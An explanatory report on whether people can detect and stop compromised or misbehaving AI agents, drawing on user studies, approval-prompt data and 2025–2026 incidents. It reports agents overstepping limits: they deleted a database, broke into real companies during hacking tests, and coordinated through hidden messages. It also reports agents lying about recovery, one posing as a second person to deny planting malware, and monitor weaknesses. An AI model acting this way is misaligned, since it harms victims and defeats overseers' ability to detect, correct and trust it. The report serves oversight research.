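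The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6% to 40% for cover letters, where the attack left an odd spelling on the page, and from 10% to 50% for a web search. For email and for choosing transport, the share rose only from 8 or 9% to 15%. Each figure for the alert comes from about 20 people, so 15% is three people.

A real product might not do as well as these results suggest, because the researchers had planted the attacks. A real alert would first have to detect an attack, as would the in-car warnings in the Massachusetts driving experiment. The paper also reports random assignment to three groups of about 100 in one place, and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set of sizes fits the percentages, which casts some doubt on how evenly the groups were matched.

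Warnings can also reassure people. Those who missed the attack often trusted AI more after seeing the stronger warnings, and one said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after them.

Technical expertise gave no visible protection in the study, though the evidence that it made people notice less is weak. People with IT expertise scored lower than everyone else with all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that experts judge the quality of the work and forget to question how the agent produced it. But the gap in the first row of the table would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and people with technical backgrounds were more likely to get the coding tasks.

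### Errors that passed the tests

Skill did help in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The results probably differ from HAT-Lab's because these defects were in the code itself, where a good programmer could find them by reading it.

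The errors in this study were planted and did not come from attacks. In a third of the tasks the defects were silent, meaning the code passed the automatic checks. In another third the agent's code visibly failed those checks, and in the rest it was correct. The volunteers fixed 39% of the silent defects and were usually confident when they missed one.

The time people spent was a better sign of success than their confidence. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. On the defects they fixed, they also spent more of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company could better judge whether its staff were checking an agent's work by timing them than by asking them, although fixing a defect takes time too.

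Halfway through, the researchers showed the volunteers how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The volunteers chose better checks and understood the results better, but they did not check more often, because they already went beyond the required test in about 92% of these tasks. Their confidence hardly changed. Some had begun to expect a trap, so the gain might fade in ordinary work. Li and colleagues propose training people on simulated attacks for similar reasons, but they measured only whether participants intended to be more careful.

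The volunteers fixed 50% of silent defects straight after a visible failure, but only 9% once the agent had done one task correctly. If attention fades that fast, people overseeing a hijacked agent may miss the harmful action, because it will probably follow a long run of good work. But the 9% is based on only 11 tasks, and over the whole experiment, volunteers fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

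*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that professional developers who supervise coding agents sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Passing tests can't guarantee that code is safe from an attacker, because harmful code can also pass them.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested deceptive websites instead of a deceptive agent. A *dark pattern* is a design that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the tasks on the other eight. They could let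 the agent continue or, if they disagreed with it, skip the task.

People did better as overseers than alone with ten of the 16 designs, equally well with four and worse with two. The 14 improvements reported in the paper's text include the four ties. On average, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing.

The agent probably deserves much of the credit. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns. It stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those are the best test of the overseer's own judgement.

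| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Across these five, people stopped the manipulation an average of 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when overseeing the agent. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, but overseeing does seem to have helped, perhaps because the agent's pause made them look. Even so, people overseeing the agent let the manipulation through nearly half the time.

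People overseeing an agent avoided more tricks than when they worked alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They protected themselves without recognising the deception, as did the truck drivers who pulled over for what might have been a fault.

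The agent in this study was also easier to oversee than a hijacked one, because it showed its actions openly and the participants had nothing to do but watch. Many people would start such a task and then do something else.

### Would people do better with more at stake?

The three experiments measured different things, so their success rates (8.6%, 39% and 85%) can't be compared directly. In all three, people mostly caught a problem when something pointed to it, such as an alert, a failed test or an agent that behaved oddly. In the first two, participants' confidence was not a sign that they had caught the problem. Participants in all three had little to lose.

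People would plausibly be more careful in real life than in these studies. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention to an agent when the work was important or risky. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' volunteers admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and some of Tang and colleagues' participants did not want an agent to spend their money at all. HAT-Lab's participants earned €9 an hour and would not have to work with a badly chosen job applicant.

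But people can be more careful only when they know a task is risky, and prompt injection can make a routine job, such as summarising a web page, dangerous. HAT-Lab's participants rated the false depression score as the most serious of the nine manipulations, yet noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of those tasks. This is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest, because the severity question seems to have told people what the attack had done, and they may not have thought about the danger while they were working.

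Extra checking also has to be directed at the right place. Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had already done some additional checking. Everyday conditions are worse in one respect, because people use agents for months, while the experiments lasted about an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Nobody seems to have tested whether people notice a hijacked agent when their own money or job depends on it, so we can only guess at the effect of higher stakes.

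### Would a better display help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display designed to make an agent's errors easier to find. The standard display listed each step the agent had taken, with screenshots. The new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge whether an agent's answers were right. Half the answers were wrong, and none involved an attack.

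With the new display, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%). The paper's averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.82 on a seven-point scale, against 3.64).

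Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement, and another design might do better. A likely reason for the extra confidence is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so mistaken reasoning put a tick beside a requirement that the agent had not met. If an attacker controlled the agent, the user could see a tick beside every requirement.

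A display would be more useful against an attack if it drew on records that the agent cannot write or change. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests marking any result the agent claims if the log contains no action that checked it, which would have flagged the tests that never ran. If the agent cannot write to or change the log, it is an independent channel. It could also show the email that HAT-Lab's agent sent and deleted, but the user or another program would still have to recognise that email as the one that mattered.

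## Do approval prompts let a user stop a compromised AI agent?

Approval prompts can let a user stop a compromised AI agent, but in the largest experiment so far most people approved the dangerous action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

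Approval prompts help with two parts of the override chain that failed in other attacks. They give the user a cue before any harm occurs, and a refusal normally takes effect, whereas Ukraine's grid operators could only watch. But the user still has to notice that one request is unlike the others and recognize that it is dangerous, and most of the testers did not.

### What the user sees

Products use four main designs, often in combination.

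| Design | What the user sees | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The command, file or recipient, with buttons to allow or refuse | Whether this action goes ahead |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Whether the agent should start |
| Standing permission | An option such as "always allow", then no prompts for that type of action | Which actions need no further prompt |
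| Automated review | Only risky steps that a second AI model has stopped | Whether a stopped action may go ahead after all |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval during the task, 16 let users limit where the agent could work, and 14 accepted written rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and asks before going outside it, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. The user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

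People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic says Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, though they probably reject many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Approving a plan is also a weak defence against prompt injection, because the agent may not read the attacker's text until after the user has approved the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that developers sometimes assume the agent will follow its plan.

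When automated review blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to ordinary approval prompts. Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

Users can't always tell which design they are getting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had allowed it. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it operates and used Gmail freely, although the ordinary chatbot needed permission to use Gmail.

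### How carefully people read prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic, and *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Nearly all the requests are presumably harmless, and a perfect reviewer might approve even more of them, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of attention is usually called *approval fatigue*, the term used in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. That is not far above the 8.6% of tasks in which HAT-Lab's users noticed something odd after a general warning, even though the testers had the dangerous command in front of them.

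The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts. It does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

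Users differ in how carefully they say they read approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 agent users. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to dismiss the prompts. Of 107 software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate their own care. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

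Prompts are only part of how professionals oversee agents. The 17 experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Many users reduce the number of prompts by approving actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

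Reports of damage also often involve missing prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most described actual harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. Problems with user review appeared in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing which files the script will change.

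Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection, so the full set is mainly evidence about agents' mistakes. The reports also can't show how often approval prompts work, because few people publish a report when a prompt keeps an agent from deleting a file.

### Why most objections are false alarms

As with the drone operators' position checks, attacks are so rare that even an attentive user would mostly object to harmless actions. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is hostile, and that the user objects to 90% of hostile actions and 2% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and 90% is far better than Anthropic's testers managed. In 10,000 actions, the user would object on average to 0.9 hostile actions and about 200 harmless ones:

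P(hostile | objection) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.0045

About 1 in 220 objections would therefore be to a hostile action. A user who answered 100 prompts a day would object twice a day, and would object to a hostile action about once every 110 days.

Each time a user objects to a harmless action, the work is interrupted, and the user usually learns that the action was fine. After months of this, the user may understandably start approving faster. Hostile actions are also easier to miss because they are rare, just as people are more likely to miss rare targets in visual searches.

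A user who approves more readily will raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer attacks. If the user objected to only 0.2% of harmless actions and 30% of hostile ones, about 1 objection in 68 would be justified, a higher share than before, but the user would miss 70% of the attacks.

Automated review could help by removing harmless actions before the user sees them. Suppose a reviewer sends 1% of harmless actions and 90% of hostile ones to the original user, whose judgement stays the same. That user would see about 100 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 2 in 7 of their objections would concern a hostile action. If the reviewer let the other actions run, the chance of stopping a hostile one would fall from 90% to 81%. That would be a loss only if the user could have kept stopping 90% of hostile actions through 10,000 prompts, which Anthropic's results make hard to believe.

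### Does automated review do better?

OpenAI's automatic reviewer removes most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within its sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but they went to the reviewer instead, which refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

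In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three serious categories, and 90.2% when the tests also covered categories such as deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the extra misses were not serious. They also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, so adding their judgement to the reviewer's would have made almost no difference.

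Li, Khabra and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they replayed 1,435 actions from developers' real sessions through Claude Code's automated review. They had marked 291 of the actions as going beyond what the user had authorised, and the review stopped six of those. In one session it allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another. Both results can be right, because Claude Code's reviewer mainly looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas the researchers, who were testing a tool of their own, checked whether the user had agreed to the actions.

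### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

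| Group | People | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because most of their rules deferred the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the agent asked about. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The rule-writing group did significantly worse than the group that approved each action, but its difference from the automated review group is not statistically significant once Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

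The automated reviewer had flagged every unrequested action, but people approved 46% of them. A filter helps much less when users approve nearly half of what it flags. However, these actions were mild, nothing real was at stake, and some participants may have wanted them. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling, so people were paying some attention to consequences. The three groups rated their sense of control similarly, so those ratings were a poor guide to how well people were protected.

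### The case for keeping prompts

Wang, Li and Tian argue that agents still need human approval because only the user knows what the user wants. A request such as "fix this bug" specifies little about what the agent may do, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead an AI reviewer. These are good reasons not to rely on automated review alone, but they don't show that people read prompts well enough to catch what it misses. Wang, Li and Tian themselves call the current form of human participation "broken".

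Approval prompts help even when users don't read them carefully. An agent that has to wait for a click can't delete hundreds of files in a few seconds, so the user has time to see where the work is heading. If the software logs each answer, an investigator can later see what the agent asked to do and what the user allowed, though not whether the user read the prompt.

People also catch some glaring errors. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* recalled asking why when an agent requested to delete the computer's C drive. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. An approval prompt is also more dependable than telling the agent to be careful, if the software around the model enforces the prompt. The model had ignored an instruction in 38 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

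### Changes with measured support

Several designs have reduced the number of prompts without making the agent less useful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent accesses sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with this system and 0.9 without it. It completed about as many tasks either way (99% and 98%). A program answered the prompts, so the test did not measure whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

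Better-timed prompts also help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished long tasks 13.54% faster when the agent asked for confirmation at intermediate points, and 81% preferred this. However, the experiment did not test security.

There is less evidence that people can use plain statements of effects as a defence. In 11 tasks where a routine command had hidden destructive effects, Zhong and colleagues' system showed Claude Code which files had changed. The agent undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still have rejected the changes. However, no person was reading the list, and a hijacked agent could not be relied on to correct itself. All of Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of each action, and those who had to approve each action individually still let through 40% of the unrequested ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a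 Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives one reason a better description may not be enough. The information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For instance, whether an email is safe to send can depend on where the agent got the attachment.

In the 16-person study, an ordinary prompt offered to "always allow" a whole tool, such as one that searches files. Li, Khabra and colleagues' version could limit the permission to one folder, and prompted the user again if the agent went outside it. People gave standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with the narrow options and 13.3% with the broad one. With the narrow options, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no prompt. In the replayed sessions, the narrow version detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, while a broad "always allow" detected none.

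These permissions may have worked better than Yan's rules because people chose them while looking at a specific file or recipient, whereas Yan's participants had to decide about all deletions or all spending before they knew what the agent would ask. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly, or tested narrow permissions with real users and a hijacked agent.

Designers can also reserve prompts for the actions that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps for later review and generally requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how its testers performed after 50 prompts, this will probably work only if such requests are rare enough for the user to read each one.

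## Who noticed and who stopped it in real incidents with AI agents?

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, the people responsible for an AI agent rarely noticed the harm while it was happening. They usually learned of it from a security alert, the victim, or logs that somebody read weeks or months later. An attacker was in control in only one of the six cases described below, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the others, agents did damage while pursuing tasks their own users or developers had given them.

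### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation found that the operation had begun in June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and took the money through a third engineer's. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a tampered developer tool.

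On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new part of the attack. He said the rest, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, was conventional and "none of it required a model". If he is right, the attackers might have reached the same computers without the AI tool. But a tool that already works inside a company can save an intruder time, and its activity may look less suspicious than an outsider's.

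Binance had identified the tool's role by 3 November, when it published its first report. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), the company had also rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. These steps could keep the attackers out but could not recover the money, because no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

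Segal also suggested that warnings of this kind of attack may arrive late because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has to admit to looking for another job before anyone can investigate. He had no information on whether this happened at Binance.

### A deleted database with no attacker

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his own account on social media, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out after the data was gone. The agent told him that he could not restore it, but he tried Replit's ordinary rollback function and it worked.

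The agent's false statement could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. He avoided that by testing the claim himself.

Nobody had hijacked this agent, so it was not compromised. Such cases are still relevant to detecting and stopping a compromised system, because the operator has to get through the same override chain with or without an attacker. They should usually be easier to detect than a hijacking, since no attacker is trying to hide the evidence.

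### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a common exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In several tests built by the security company Irregular, a configuration mistake left the models connected to the real internet, and they broke into real companies.

Anthropic discovered its cases by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, from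 January, which the first search had missed and Anthropic found in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene if anyone had been watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers pick a share s of the runs at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the six is

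P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)⁶

A 1% sample would include one about 6% of the time and a 10% sample about 47% of the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

In the case that most concerned Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

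Some models stopped by themselves. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped each time it identified the company as real. One of Anthropic's internal models did the same, but probably by luck, since it usually carried on attacking when Anthropic reran it from various points in the incident. The model in the January incident broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

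Irregular said it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, about two months after the Gemini intrusions. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also broken into another company during an Irregular test. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, criticised Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for slow detection and for not monitoring their models in real time.

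These tests ran without some of the safeguards in commercial products, so they do not show how often a customer's agent would behave this way. Anthropic later found that the automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and that new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because it treated as true Mythos 5's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. A human supervisor who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

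### OpenAI's four warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking hacking tests and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages on a shared software server and to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report lists the dates when staff saw signs of trouble.

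| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know what this team had seen |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the server failed, then signs that agents had taken it over | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
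| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests and investigating more widely |

Staff noticed the cue on 27 June but did not judge it serious enough to stop the test. They had an innocent explanation, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The repairs in July helped only briefly, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

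Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate threats from routine noise, flagged the activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff removed the intruder and replaced stolen credentials without knowing who was running the agents. They used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to switch models to do this because the commercial ones refused to process the attack data.

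The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to the company's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that people had responded more slowly than the software.

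On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data were safe. Two days later, OpenAI received the alert that led it to discover what had happened, but only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

Stopping the agents took more than ending their test. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. An agent based on another internal model had already used material earlier agents had left to regain administrator access. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It could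 not undo the agents' downloads of four private code collections from Hugging Face.

The messages also influenced other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares such messages to a computer worm because text that hijacks one agent could make it pass the text to the next. The messages exploited the same weakness as prompt injection, although no human attacker wrote them.

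### A British test that staff stopped

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closest to catching its agents while they were still acting. It had deliberately given them internet access for a hacking test that ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. On 28 July, AISI detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity, and Pinsent Masons reports that it then ended the tests. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

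In one of these attacks, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. While the agent was still running, an outsider warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account, posing as another person, to support its denial. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but this case shows that an agent may hide its actions even without an attacker. AISI believes the attempts failed and did no real-world harm.

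### Where the first warning came from

| Incident | Who or what discovered it | Delay | What stopped it | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance's AI tool | The company's investigation | Up to two weeks after the tool's misuse | Nothing before the theft | $6.3 billion stolen |
| Replit | The user | Not until the data had gone | Nothing before the deletion | None to the data, which the user restored |
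| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The victim's automated monitoring | Days for the victim, longer for OpenAI | The victim removed the agents, then OpenAI shut them down | Private code and data taken |
| Anthropic, four incidents | A later review | Up to seven months | No person; one model stopped itself | Data taken, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems |
| Google, three incidents | Apparently a later review | About two months | The model stopped itself | None, according to Google |
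| AISI | Its staff, from unusual data transfers | Up to three days | Staff ended the tests | None known |

No live supervisor discovered the problem in any of the six cases by reading what the agent was doing. Such a supervisor might have caught it, but in most of the tests nobody was watching closely. The two fastest discoveries in the tests, at Hugging Face and AISI, came from computer and network activity, which was evidence that did not depend on the agents' own accounts of their work.

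### Incidents that companies did not announce

Companies choose most of what the public learns about these incidents. Google knew about the Gemini intrusions in July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. According to Willison, Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. After Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US rules requiring disclosure.

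*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. The public did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports delays within the government as well.

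Outsiders found other cases. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The organisation that runs Wikipedia then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits there too. Three of those researchers later reported an undisclosed attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, another public software library.

As with the attacks on industrial plants, the public record isn't enough to estimate how often supervisors succeed, because it leaves out unnoticed intrusions and probably most quick successes. The press did report a short incident at Meta, in which an AI agent's wrong advice gave employees unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours (Bonifield, 2026).

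Even a timely disclosure may need correcting. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

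## What would a working override for an AI agent require?

A working override for an AI agent would need evidence the agent can't alter, a stop that doesn't depend on the agent, a safe state to stop in, enough time to act, and a practised rule for when to stop. Engineers have long built versions of all five into factories and chemical plants. They can build a rough equivalent of each for an agent with privileged access, but the comparison fails in places, often because an agent can take far more kinds of action than a pump can.

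### Evidence the agent cannot alter

A mechanical gauge on a tank shows the real level even if an attacker has altered the control-room screen. Plants apply the same idea to alarms. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, cites industry guidance that a safety alarm should be independent of the process control system unless that system also meets safety standards.

For an agent, the closest equivalent is a log that another program writes, such as an email server's record of sent messages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends running agents without write access to logs, using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. In one of its examples,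 an agent has broad access so that it can install security patches. When a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs", the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

A log is much harder to read than a gauge. Agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and Hugging Face's staff needed AI to work through theirs. Even an accurate log can fail to reveal an attack. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The log records these actions correctly, but they look like routine work.

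An operator could approximate a gauge by watching a few totals that matter in any task, such as money paid out, records deleted or accounts created. Those totals should come from the bank or the database where possible, because an agent's tools sometimes act outside what its platform monitors.

### A stop that does not pass through the agent

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to stop a machine. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without disabling other protections such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart it. Designers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

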